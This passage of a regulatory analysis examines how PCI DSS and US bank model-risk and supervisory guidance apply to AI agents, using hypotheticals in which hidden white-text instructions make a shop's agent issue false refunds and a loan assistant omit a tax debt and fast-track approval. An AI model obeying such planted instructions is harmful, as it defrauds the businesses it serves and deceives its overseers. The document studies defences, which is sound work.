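To put a system out of scope, the merchant must isolate it so well that it could not affect the security of account data "even if that component was compromised". This test works well for agents. The merchant should assume that an attacker fully controls the model, and then determine what the model could reach.

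| What the shop's agent can do | In scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read customer records that include full card numbers | Yes | It processes account data. |
| Connect freely to the system that holds card numbers, though its job never requires it | Yes | It has unrestricted connectivity. |
| Edit the web page that contains the payment form | Yes | An attacker could use it to redirect customers' card details. |
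| See order numbers only, and request refunds through an isolated service | Probably not | Even under an attacker's control, it could not affect the security of account data. |

The agent in the last row has the best design for protecting card numbers, so PCI DSS may not apply to it, even though it can still refund the boots.

Many support agents may end up in scope for PCI DSS by accident, because customers email card numbers unprompted. When this happens, the standard lets merchants either bring the inbox into scope and secure it, or securely delete the data and take measures to stop people sending more. An agent that reads each email on arrival will have processed the number before anyone deletes it, so a merchant that wants to keep its agent out of scope would need ordinary software to strip out card numbers first.

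### The Council's AI principles

The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) issued its first guidance on AI, *New Guidance*, in March 2025. It covered only assessors' own use of AI tools. On 11 September 2025, Andrew Jamieson published principles for merchants and other businesses on the Council's blog. These are also guidance, sorted into what AI systems should not be, should be and may be. They begin with the only "must", which is that AI systems "must be deployed and managed in compliance with applicable PCI SSC requirements".

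The "must" creates no new duty, because those requirements already applied, but it rules out an excuse for not meeting them. The PCI Security Standards Council acknowledges that AI systems often work in ways that are hard to break down and understand, but says this doesn't remove the need to meet any requirement.

The Council addresses prompt injection under the principle that AI systems should be "protected against malicious input and malformed output". It says that prompt injection and data poisoning "exploit an unsecured interface to the AI system", and recommends controlling the input and commands that the system can receive and act upon, and filtering its output.

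The premise of an unsecured interface is doubtful for hidden instructions, because the shop's inbox exists to receive text from strangers. The shop can encrypt the connection, verify the sender and scan the attachments, and the model will still read the white text together with its orders. A merchant who takes the phrase literally may try to secure the interface, even though the attack arrives through the same channel as customers' messages. "Malformed output" is also a poor fit, since the agent's refund request is well formed. The advice to control which commands the system can act on is much better, because ordinary software can enforce it whatever the model has read.

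The Council also recommends treating the AI as a potential "malicious insider" in threat analysis and incident rehearsals, a comparison that fits the attack far better. An insider has a valid account and real permissions, so the merchant can't rely on either as proof of good intentions. Shops use limits, spot checks and a manager's approval for large amounts to guard against cashiers who issue false refunds. These controls also work on an AI agent, whether or not it can recognise an attack.

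Several other principles would limit what a hijacked agent could do or help the shop investigate afterwards:

- The agent should have only the access its job requires, under credentials of its own that the shop can revoke.
- Logs should, where possible, record the prompts and the model's reasoning, and a named person should answer for what the agent does.
- An agent that handles payments could receive tokens or single-use card numbers instead of real ones.

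A token is a stand-in that the payment provider can match to the real card number, and a single-use number stops working after one purchase, so either is of little value to a thief. The Council also suggests limits on how much an agent can spend, how often and with which merchant, but notes that PCI requirements don't cover such limits.

If customers put card numbers in their emails, the full record of prompts kept under the logging advice will contain those numbers, and the shop must protect the log as stored account data. The standard's guidance on code review includes checking that sensitive data does not end up in logs. The shop would need to mask card numbers before it records anything.

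### The October 2026 guidance

In October 2026 the Council published a longer document, *Security Considerations for AI Systems*, which is no more binding than the principles. IT Business Net's copy of the Council's press release, *PCI SSC Publishes Additional Guidance on Securing AI in Payment Environments* (2026), includes a note that the guidance is not mandatory and that the standard takes precedence. Malone, in *Just Published*, calls the document an information supplement, and under PCI DSS such supplements do not "supersede, replace, or extend" any requirement.

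According to *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026), the PCI Security Standards Council advises against combining access to sensitive data, outside communication, and unrestricted input from untrusted sources in one AI system. If a task requires all three, the merchant should divide it among agents with different permissions. This advice helps against hidden instructions because it doesn't depend on securing the interface and limits the damage even when the model is fooled.

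At the boot shop, one agent could read emails and pass requests to a second agent that issues refunds. This doesn't help much if the first agent forwards the customer's words, because the hidden white text would go with them. A fixed form with an order number and a reason code would keep that text out, but the first agent could still follow the email's instructions and fill in the form with a refund request for the boots. The second agent therefore has to check something the customer can't write, such as whether the warehouse has received the return.

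The Council also recommends testing the safeguards early, including by trying to bypass them. It allows a person to approve each task, or the agent to act under monitoring, with a defined list of permitted actions, triggers for shutting it down and procedures for reversing what it did. For agents with access to unencrypted card data, Pogorelec reports, the Council calls for explicit human approval of any action involving that data. The Council also warns that reviewers may trust AI output too much. Someone who approves three hundred refunds a day may not look closely at each one.

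### Agents that pay for cardholders

In the boots case the agent works for the shop, but an agent can also work for the shopper, and then the shop may be the attacker. For example, a product page could carry a hidden instruction telling any visiting agent to choose the most expensive model. In an interview for the PCI Security Standards Council's *The AI Exchange*, the security company Jscrambler listed prompt injection among the main risks of AI in payment security.

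The Council's 2025 principles mention agents that pay on behalf of cardholders and recommend tokens or single-use numbers for them. Such products are arriving. PYMNTS's *PayPal Sets Virtual Card Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that PayPal's terms for virtual cards used in agent purchases took effect on 23 November 2026. A virtual card protects the real card number but does not show whether the shopper wanted the purchase.

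EMVCo, the technical body that manages the EMV specifications for card payments, has released a draft framework for payments made by AI agents. The framework would let the parties to a card payment see what the consumer authorised the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). The trade publication Digital Transactions (2026) reports that later versions may include "Know Your Agent" features.

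If the shopper authorised boots for up to $200, a bank that knew this could refuse a $900 purchase of gift cards. It could not detect a hidden instruction that raised the price of the boots from $120 to $190, because the purchase would still match what the shopper allowed. Such a check would catch more if shoppers stated more precisely what they want, but many people use an agent to avoid that effort.

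### The refund, requirement by requirement

Suppose the shop's own developers built the support agent, and it is in scope for PCI DSS because customers send card numbers to the inbox. Five of the standard's twelve requirements apply most directly to the refund.

**Requirement 6 (secure software)** could prevent the loss if the developers read it carefully. They must review their software before release, and the Council suggests that reviews check its behaviour for logical vulnerabilities. A reviewer who looked only for coding errors might find nothing wrong, but a good reviewer would notice that the refund tool pays out without checking for a return. Adding that check in ordinary code would stop the boots email from working, however persuasive its wording.

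**Requirement 7 (access by business need)** would limit the damage but not stop the refund. The agent needs to issue refunds, so it keeps that permission, just as the clinic's assistant kept its right to send records. It can lose all other permissions, such as viewing other customers' card details or changing where a refund goes. The Council's remark that spending limits on payment tokens lie outside PCI requirements suggests that a $50 ceiling on refunds does not count as an access restriction, though this is unclear.

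**Requirement 10 (logging and monitoring)** would not detect the attack as it happened, for the same reason as the clinic's audit logs. If the shop followed the principles and recorded prompts, an investigator could at least find the white text afterwards, but only once someone suspected a problem, perhaps because the accounts showed more refunds than returned boots.

The regular testing under **Requirement 11** would probably miss the flaw too. A vulnerability scanner mostly looks for known weaknesses such as outdated software. A penetration tester could find the problem in minutes by emailing the agent, but only if the shop asked for that. Polygraf AI's *PCI-DSS and AI Tools* warns that standard penetration tests are not designed to find AI-specific problems, and recommends adding prompt injection tests. The point is sound, although Polygraf AI is a vendor with an interest in the matter.

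**Requirement 12 (policies and programmes)** would help mainly after an attack. It includes the incident response plan, which under the Council's principles should cover the possibility of an agent becoming a malicious insider. If a vendor supplies the agent, the shop must also monitor the vendor's compliance, but it can meet that duty even if the vendor isn't compliant.

Requirement 12 also governs "targeted risk analysis". Laudermilk, in *Including AI Risks within Your Targeted Risk Analysis*, a presentation for a Council community meeting, warned that attackers could exploit agents to expose card numbers or accept transactions. But a targeted risk analysis is narrower than the risk analysis HIPAA requires. A merchant uses it, for example, to decide how often to re-evaluate systems it believes are safe from malware. It probably doesn't oblige the merchant to analyse every way its agent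 could go wrong.

The refund exposes no account data, because the money goes back to the card that paid for the boots and the agent never needs to see the card number. An assessor could therefore find every requirement in place at a shop that loses $480 to each customer who learns the trick, and the shop would probably not face the duties that follow a card data compromise. The standard's focus on card data makes some sense, because the shop bears the loss from a false refund and has a strong reason to prevent it, whereas a leaked card number mostly hurts cardholders and their banks. The Council's principles go further than the standard and recommend protecting AI systems against attacks aimed at fraudulent payments.

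If the instruction in white text were to send another customer's card details instead, the standard would offer much more protection. Merchants must make stored card numbers unreadable, for instance by encrypting them, and the standard bars most of them from keeping the card verification code after a payment has gone through. An agent that could not decrypt the numbers would have nothing useful to send.

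### Risks that a merchant cannot remove

PCI DSS has two formal routes for merchants who can't meet a requirement as written. One is compensating controls, which are part of the standard's usual "defined approach". A merchant with a "legitimate and documented technical or business constraint" can use other measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. The merchant must document these measures every year, and the assessor must review and validate them.

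The boot shop could cite the lack of a complete fix for hidden instructions as its technical constraint and offer the warehouse check and human approval for large refunds as compensating controls. A strict assessor might object that the constraint is self-imposed, because the shop could remove the agent's refund tool. The shop may not need compensating controls for Requirement 6.2.4, where the wording "prevent or mitigate" already allows partial solutions.

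The customised approach lets the merchant design its own controls to meet a requirement's stated objective, and the assessor devises tests to suit them. The Council intends it for organisations with mature risk management, such as those with a dedicated department, and expects the result to be at least as secure as the defined approach. The customised approach also involves more paperwork, so a small shop is unlikely to choose it.

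For hidden instructions, the customised approach could be stricter than the ordinary one. Requirement 6.2.4's objective is that software "cannot be exploited via common attacks and related vulnerabilities". No merchant can honestly promise that about the model alone. The shop has a better argument if it treats the agent, the refund tool and the warehouse check as one piece of software. An attacker may still fool the model, but the system pays out only when the boots have come back. The assessor could test that claim by sending the agent planted instructions and checking whether any money leaves the shop.

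## Bank model risk guidance: what counts as a model

The guidance known as SR 11-7 shaped how American banks managed their models for fifteen years. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which acts through tools, so it does not cover the systems that attackers target with hidden instructions. SR 11-7 still matters because banks tested their first language models under it and because the new guidance keeps much of its method.

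Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets uses an AI assistant to handle small-business loan applications. The assistant summarises each applicant's documents for a loan officer, routes the application to a quick or a full review, and pays out the loan after the officer approves it. A bakery that owes $200,000 in back taxes applies. Its accounts disclose the debt in a note on page 30, but they also contain an instruction in white text to leave the debt out of the summary and choose the quick review. The assistant does both, and the officer approves a loan that the bank would normally refuse.

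### The old and new definitions

Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to have independent staff validate every "model", meaning test whether it worked as intended, and to review each model at least once a year. These expectations did not apply to tools that were not models. The 2011 wording below comes from the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), a version the FDIC adopted in 2017 with minor changes. The new wording comes from the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

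| Element | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of tool | A "quantitative method, system, or approach" | A "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" | Narrower |
| What it applies | "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" | "statistical, economic, or financial theories" | Narrower |
| What it produces | "quantitative estimates" | "quantitative estimates" | None |
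| Qualitative inputs | Allowed, "provided that the output is quantitative in nature" | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Named exclusions | Qualitative approaches | Simple arithmetic; rule-based software with no such theory behind it; generative and agentic AI | Longer list |
| Expectation for tools outside the definition | "a rigorous control process" | Whatever controls the bank's own governance finds appropriate | Weaker |

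Most of these changes have little to do with AI. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), infers that the agencies wanted the guidance to cover fewer systems and to give more certainty to banks that had wondered whether a spreadsheet counted. Orrick, another law firm, adds in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that banks and the OCC had complained of the old guidance "being applied more prescriptively than intended", especially at community banks.

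### Does a language model produce quantitative estimates?

A language model easily meets the first half of either definition. It is complex, and it is statistical because it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities are quantitative estimates. SR 11-7 also described a model as having a reporting component that turns its estimates into useful business information, and the finished text is arguably such information.

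The probabilities in this argument are about words, but the loan officer needs to know whether the bakery will repay. A 91% chance that the next word is "stable" doesn't estimate the chance of repayment. The argument would also make the autocomplete in the bank's email program a model. The 2011 condition that the output be "quantitative in nature" suggests that its drafters meant the result a bank uses.

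On that narrower reading, the answer depends on which of its three jobs the assistant is doing. A summary is prose, and the assistant copies any figures in it from the accounts rather than estimating them. But if the officer asks it to rate the bakery's risk from 1 to 10, the output is a number and arguably an estimate.

Routing is harder to classify. Conventional software would calculate the probability that an application needs a full review and compare it with a cut-off, and that software would be a model under both definitions if it were complex enough. The assistant does the same job but answers with the word "quick" rather than a probability, so it would count as a model only if the definitions are read by purpose rather than literally.

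Paying out a loan is an action, not an estimate, so the function that could lose money fastest fits the definition of a model least. SR 11-7 at least called for "a rigorous control process" for tools that weren't models, though it didn't describe one.

### What validators look for

Model risk management was designed for tools such as credit models, which use a business's income, debts and payment history to estimate how likely it is to default within a year. SR 26-2 keeps the three parts of validation from the 2011 guidance: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. It also keeps that guidance's principle of "effective challenge", which applies throughout.

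**Conceptual soundness** is whether the model's design makes sense. Validators ask why the developers chose their variables, what they assumed, and whether their data resembles the bank's own customers. The 2011 guidance also recommended sensitivity analysis, in which validators change an input slightly and see how much the output changes. A large jump can mean the model is unstable.

This technique could expose the bakery's trick, because adding one sentence to forty pages of accounts is a small change that removes a $200,000 debt from the summary. But validators usually vary the figures, and they would have to think of adding an instruction instead. The old guidance also recommended testing extreme values, which helps even less because an instruction isn't an extreme value.

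**Outcomes analysis** compares the model's output with what later happened. If a credit model gave a thousand businesses a 2% chance of default each, about twenty of them should have defaulted. A summary makes no forecast, so it can't be checked this way. Validators could instead compare it with the original accounts, and would then notice the missing debt. They would probably record it as an ordinary omission, because the white text doesn't show on the page.

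**Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still works as conditions change. SR 26-2 lists changes in "products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance, or market conditions", but not an attacker discovering a better wording. The 2011 guidance went further in one respect by expecting banks to ensure that only approved people could alter a model's code. That is a security control, but the bakery changed what the assistant did without touching its code.

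**Effective challenge** means critical analysis by experts with enough independence to be objective and enough standing to force changes. It is the most promising of the four for dealing with hidden instructions. A good challenger might question the assumption that an applicant's documents are only evidence, and test it by planting instructions in a few of them. Neither version of the guidance suggests this.

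Both texts describe inputs only as data that may be inaccurate, incomplete or unrepresentative. Even "misuse" refers to the bank's own mistake of applying a model to a purpose it doesn't suit. Banks deal with dishonest applicants every day, but when a bakery lies about its income, the credit model still performs the calculation its developers chose, using a false number. A hidden instruction replaces the task, and data quality checks aren't designed to detect that.

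In one way the framework suits the problem better than a duty to fix flaws, because it accepts that some risk will remain. The 2011 guidance stated that model risk "cannot be eliminated" and recommended limits on how a bank uses a model, which is close to David C's advice on residual risk. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) builds on the same principle and argues that, with agents, analysts generally cannot list the dangerous scenarios in advance. That is certainly true when an adversary devises the scenarios. This is a reason to rely less on a longer list of tests and more on limits, such as a payment system that blocks any payment the officer has not approved, whatever the assistant requests.

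### What ten thousand clean documents prove

Suppose the bank's validators run the assistant on 10,000 ordinary applications, chosen at random, and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* documents is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, they set that chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

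They can then be 95% confident that the assistant fails on fewer than about three in 10,000 applications. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean tests.

This is a strong result for similar documents but, like the clinic's test on normal letters, it provides no bound for documents that an attacker writes. Suppose the assistant obeys every hidden instruction it reads, and one application in 100,000 contains one. A sample of 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of including none of them, so an assistant with no resistance would usually pass this test. The 0.03% bound would still be correct, since the overall failure rate would be 0.001%. But that rate depends on how many applicants hide instructions, and it could rise a hundredfold in the week after someone posts a working example online.

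If an attack works only 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries still has about a 63% chance of at least one success, by the earlier formula for repeated attempts. With 300 tries, the chance is about 95%. A fraudster with a few shell companies could send applications to many banks that use the same assistant. The odds would rise if the fraudster learned from failures and fall if a bank spotted the pattern and blocked the sender.

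Testing with planted instructions gives better evidence. If the assistant follows none of the instructions planted in 300 documents, the same shortcut puts the attack success rate below about 1%, but only for attacks like those tested.

*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader version of this point, based on work at Prometeia, a firm that validates AI systems for financial institutions. It describes benchmarks as "sampling instruments", warns that averages can hide rare but severe failures, and calls for adversarial tests wherever the stakes are high. It also recommends that validators inspect an agent's tool calls, because a correct-looking answer can conceal an unsafe step, and retest whenever the underlying model changes. It is a position paper with no measurements, but its advice on adversarial tests follows from how averages work.

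### How banks tested language models under SR 11-7

Some banks treated language models as models under the guidance despite the words "quantitative estimates" in its definition. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025) set out a full validation programme for language models under SR 11-7 in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*. They work at Wells Fargo but wrote in their own names, so the paper shows how specialists at one large bank approached the problem, not necessarily what the bank did. Their examples include a tool that summarises customers' phone calls and one that gathers outside research for credit memos, which is similar to the bakery case.

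They would have validators check that a summary captures all the key points, misrepresents no facts and reads well. To catch invented facts, they suggest using software to test whether each statement contradicts the source, or generating several summaries and looking for disagreements. Since these automated checks also make mistakes, people should review a sample.

None of these checks would reliably catch the hidden instruction in the bakery's accounts. A summary that omits the tax debt doesn't contradict the accounts. If the assistant follows the instruction every time, repeated summaries will agree with one another. The completeness check could reveal the omission, but validators apply it to a sample of test documents, and the bakery's accounts arrive after the tool is in use.

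Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend robustness tests that alter the input text, including passages that a tool has retrieved from other documents, and check that the output stays similar. These tests come close to covering hidden instructions, which would be in those passages. But the recommended alterations are synonyms, misspellings and changes of order, which all preserve the meaning, so they don't test what happens when an attacker adds an instruction.

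The paper does list a "high risk of adversarial attack" among the weaknesses that outcomes analysis should address, but the method it then describes sorts ordinary inputs into groups and finds those on which the model performs badly. It also recommends filters for harmful prompts and extensive tests for jailbreaks, both aimed mainly at what users type. It lists malicious exploitation under cybersecurity in a table of "non-model" risks, so in a large bank a different department may handle it. The model validators may then assume that the security team has tested the assistant, while the security team sees a tool that has already passed validation.

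One control the paper proposes for some uses is that qualified people review every output before anyone relies on it, and that no output go straight into an automated workflow. This would help a good deal, because it would rule out an assistant that pays out loans by itself. It would help less with the summary, because an officer who has to read all forty pages to check it gains little from having it.

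Other accounts from the period also describe a poor fit. *Responsible Innovation* (2025) reports that model risk practices often worked poorly because outside developers revealed little about how their models worked or what data they were trained on, and that institutions were moving towards continuous monitoring after launch. Michael Hsu, a former head of the OCC, argued in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that fitting AI into an existing framework would be a category error.

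### Reading footnote 3

The agencies excluded these systems from the guidance in a four-sentence footnote. They described generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and put them out of scope for that reason. The reason concerns timing. The agencies did not find that the systems carry little risk or that their output is not quantitative, and they still call them "models". A language model that estimates the bakery's chance of default as 4% is therefore out of scope, although it produces the kind of number the definition describes.

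Under the third sentence, a bank should use its existing practices for managing risk to decide which controls suit any tool the guidance doesn't cover. Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean that generative and agentic tools are "not exempted" from the expectations that apply to banks in general. That seems right, but the sentence doesn't mention validation, independent review or testing, so a bank with careless governance can follow it literally and still end up with poor controls.

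The OCC's covering bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), repeats the first two sentences in both its highlights and its background section but omits the third, so bankers who read only the bulletin could miss it. Under the fourth sentence, the guidance still applies to traditional models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, such as a machine-learning model that scores card payments for fraud.

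SR 26-2 doesn't define "generative" or "agentic", so there will be borderline cases. For example, the bank could restrict its assistant to answering only "quick" or "full". Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish such bounded outputs from uses that generate new text. The restricted assistant may be back in scope if the exclusion depends on the use, but it stays out if the exclusion depends on the technology, because the underlying model can still generate new text. The bakery's instruction works the same way in either case, since it only has to make the assistant answer "quick".

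An excluded tool can also supply data to a model that is in scope. The bank might have its assistant extract each applicant's debts from the accounts and pass the figures to a conventional credit model. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, notes that auditors already trace data from generative tools through credit models and into the reserves that banks hold against expected losses. Anyone validating the credit model should assess the quality of its inputs, which could lead them to examine the assistant. This is probably the best basis SR 26-2 offers for addressing hidden instructions. It covers the missing tax debt, though only as a data error, and doesn't cover the routing or the payment.

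### The $30 billion threshold and the promise not to criticise

Even for models within its scope, SR 26-2 places fewer demands on banks than SR 11-7 did. The agencies expect it to be "most relevant" to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that uses unusually many or unusually complex models, or whose business goes beyond traditional community banking. The Federal Reserve and the OCC had no such threshold in 2011, and the FDIC's was $1 billion. If a $5 billion bank used the loan assistant from the example, the guidance would probably not apply to its conventional credit model either.

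The agencies also state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisory criticism is an examiner's formal finding that a bank has a problem it should correct. Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the 2011 text was not formally binding either, but that it referred so often to "supervisory expectations" that banks couldn't be sure how examiners would treat a departure from it.

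A footnote limits the promise. Supervisors may still act on "violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. That power comes from statute, so the exclusion of generative AI doesn't remove it. In the bakery's case, an examiner could not fault the bank merely for skipping the validation steps in SR 26-2, but might be able to object if the bank knew that instructions in strangers' documents could influence its lending and did nothing. One bad loan to a bakery is unlikely to amount to an unsafe practice at a bank with $80 billion in assets, but several hundred such loans might.

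It is unclear how readily examiners would use this exception. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because they could hinder oversight of risks from AI. If the policies do have that effect, examiners may hesitate to call a weakness unsafe before it has caused a loss.

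### Relief or void

Many in the industry welcomed the exclusion. The OCC (2026) presented the new guidance as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden, and the American Bankers Association saw room for responsible innovation. FINOS, a finance industry body for open-source software, called SR 11-7 "always an awkward fit" for systems whose behaviour depends on a prompt, a set of tools and a vendor's unannounced updates. It thinks banks now start from a clearer position than when they had to defend such systems under rules that didn't quite cover them.

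The best argument for relief is that the old tests took effort but didn't measure the right thing. American Banker's article on regulatory silence describes full validation before launch as "nearly impossible" for tools that vendors keep changing and that staff keep applying to new tasks. It also argues that delay makes banks less safe, because attackers don't wait for validation and a bank may be unable to deploy defensive AI in time. This argument has some force for hidden instructions. A bank could spend months establishing that its assistant fails on fewer than 0.03% of ordinary applications and be no better protected against one like the bakery's. But the article calls the exclusion "not a reprieve" and doesn't treat it as permission to do nothing.

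Critics say the exclusion leaves a gap. Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models but objects to "removing a framework without replacing it". The old guidance gave each model a named owner, an independent validator, performance thresholds and required monitoring. When several agents pass work to one another, the article argues, mistakes spread and no one is clearly accountable for them. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) also notes that the main American framework for bank models doesn't cover the agents now entering consumer finance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) says that supervisors lack a shared vocabulary for discussing agents with banks, and that the exclusion has made this worse.

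The first of these critics also expects the label "guidance" to mean little in practice, because the Government Accountability Office concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That conclusion supports the critic's view less than it seems to, because the Act determines which documents agencies must submit to Congress, and a document can count as a rule for that purpose without binding any bank.

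The protection against hidden instructions that banks lost in April 2026 was mostly institutional. SR 11-7 expected someone independent of the developers to examine each model before its first use, with the authority to block or restrict it if they found serious deficiencies. It never called for tests with planted documents, but a validator who had heard of the attack could have kept the assistant away from the payment system. Large banks can keep this arrangement voluntarily, and many probably will because they already employ the people, but a bank in a hurry now has less reason to.

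Other countries have kept AI within their model risk rules. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority applies its model risk principles to all models that inform business decisions, including AI, and amended those principles six days after SR 26-2 appeared. Canada's guideline also covers AI explicitly and takes effect in May 2027. A British bank would struggle to argue that an assistant that summarises and routes loan applications doesn't inform its decisions. Its validators could still miss the white text if they tested the assistant only on applications without hidden instructions.

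American supervisors have continued to work on the subject since April. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report from June that examiners had begun to ask banks about AI during routine examinations. The agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, but had not issued it when the consultancy CRA (2026) reviewed the guidance in July. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", its new term for AI. The framework is intended mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

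## Other duties that bank and broker supervisors apply

SR 26-2 excludes language models, but a bank that uses one must still protect customer information, operate safely, oversee its suppliers and obey consumer credit law. These duties apply whether or not a tool counts as a model. Most are broad, and the most specific one comes from a law against discrimination in lending.

### Threats to customer information

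The banking agencies issued joint information security standards under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 statute that covers financial privacy. The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) summarises them. Each bank must have a security programme that keeps customer information confidential, protects it against "any anticipated threats or hazards", and guards against unauthorised access or use that could cause a customer "substantial harm or inconvenience". The agencies call these standards guidelines, but they have more force than SR 26-2 because the OCC can order a bank that does not meet them to submit a plan to fix the problem.

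As under HIPAA, the bank starts with a risk assessment, identifying reasonably foreseeable threats and judging how likely and how damaging they are. A bank would struggle to argue that hidden instructions are unforeseeable. Michael Hsu, who had recently been head of the OCC, named indirect prompt injection in a 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre and described attackers who "embed malicious instructions into documents that the AI reads".

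The OCC's own warnings have been less specific. Its June 2026 cybersecurity report discusses AI only as a tool for attackers, who can use it to find vulnerabilities, deceive staff and write malware that adapts to defences. It doesn't consider that attackers might get in through a bank's own AI. A month earlier, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC listed data poisoning and "cybersecurity threats" among the challenges of more advanced AI. A bank that relied only on these documents could miss hidden instructions, but they would be a poor excuse because the standards require the bank to make its own assessment of threats.

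The closest match in the June report is an older fraud, in which criminals use business email to send banks false payment instructions. A hidden instruction deceives software in much the same way. Banks already counter the email fraud, for example by calling the customer back on a number they have on file. The equivalent for an agent is a payment system that confirms payments with a source the document's author can't control.

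The standards also cover unauthorised *use* of customer information as well as access, which avoids one of the difficulties with HIPAA's access rules. Suppose white text in a loan application makes the bank's assistant search a depositor's account and put the balance in its reply. The assistant had permission to open the account, but the stranger who wrote the text had no right to use the information.

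The customer information rules are less useful in the case of the bakery that hid its tax debt, because they protect personal information about people who use the bank for personal, family or household purposes, and the bakery's accounts concern a business. The trick also caused the bank to make a bad loan, which a different set of standards covers, and exposed nobody's data.

### Safe and sound banking

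The agencies' safety and soundness standards apply to all of a bank's business. According to the OCC's summary, a bank should have internal controls and information systems suited to its size and the risk of its activities, effective risk assessment, and adequate procedures to "safeguard and manage assets". Its internal auditors should also adequately test and review its information systems.

These terms fit the bakery case well because money that leaves the bank on a loan it would normally refuse is an asset the bank failed to safeguard. Applying them doesn't require deciding whether a sentence is software or whether a summary is an estimate. The audit standard also partly replaces the independent validator that was expected under SR 11-7, though it doesn't specify which tests are adequate.

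Larger banks face further standards on risk governance and board oversight. These currently apply to OCC-supervised banks with at least $50 billion in assets, so they would cover the $80 billion bank in the example if it had a national charter. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion, which would exempt most of these banks.

Examiners also have less freedom to act on a weakness before it causes serious losses. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a final rule that defines an "unsafe or unsound practice" and sets standards for "matters requiring attention", the notices in which examiners tell a bank's board to correct a problem. According to PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026), the rule raises the threshold for both. Sanneh's *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026) reports that the rule directs examiners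 to concentrate on material financial risks.

If the bakery's loan were for $200,000, it would be 0.00025% of the bank's assets. An examiner who wanted the assistant disconnected from the payment system would therefore have to show that the weakness was material even though the loss was not. The examiner could do so by arguing that the same white text might work on every application the assistant reads, but would have to predict what attackers will do, while the bank could point to its record of one small loss.

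### When a supplier provides the model

The bank probably bought its assistant from a vendor, so the agencies' current guidance on third-party risk, issued in June 2023, would apply. The agencies expect banks to oversee vendors more closely when they support "critical activities". These include activities that could expose the bank to significant risk if the vendor failed, or that significantly affect customers. Handling loan applications would probably qualify. The guidance also lists factors to consider when negotiating a contract and monitoring the vendor. A bank could use those lists to ask for attack test results and for notice before the vendor changes the underlying model.

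In September 2026 the agencies, joined by the regulator of credit unions, proposed a shorter replacement. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the proposal would drop both the critical activities category and the lists of factors. Oversight would instead focus on "higher-risk" relationships, those whose disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law or materially harm the bank's finances.

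"Disrupted" is an awkward test for hidden instructions, because the assistant that handled the bakery's application was working normally and the vendor's service never went down. HIPAA's definition of malicious software has the same problem. Under the proposal, banks should also consider the magnitude and likelihood of harm from a relationship, so a careful bank could still rank the assistant as high-risk.

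Other parts of the proposal would suit this problem better. The agencies accept that a young technology company may be unable to share everything a bank asks for, and would let the bank rely on compensating factors. A bank that can't see how the vendor trained its model could run its own tests with planted instructions, or limit how much the assistant can pay out. Banks could also share the work through a consortium, which is especially useful here because an attack that works on one bank's assistant may well work at every other bank that bought the same product.

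The agencies also say they don't expect banks to eliminate third-party risk, so they aren't demanding a fix that nobody has. But the bank would still be liable for what its suppliers do when they perform regulated banking activities.

The 2023 guidance still applies. The agencies plan to withdraw it only when they finish the new version, and they have extended the comment deadline to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Neither version is binding. Both are also limited by their focus on the vendor, because the model of a solvent, honest and well-defended vendor may still follow instructions that an applicant hides in white text.

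### The OCC's framework for super intelligence

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, which gives examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use "super intelligence" (SI). SI is a term for AI that the OCC took from an executive order published a month earlier, and it includes an ordinary loan assistant. The OCC used SI to help prepare the framework, had a person review and approve it, and expects to update it regularly.

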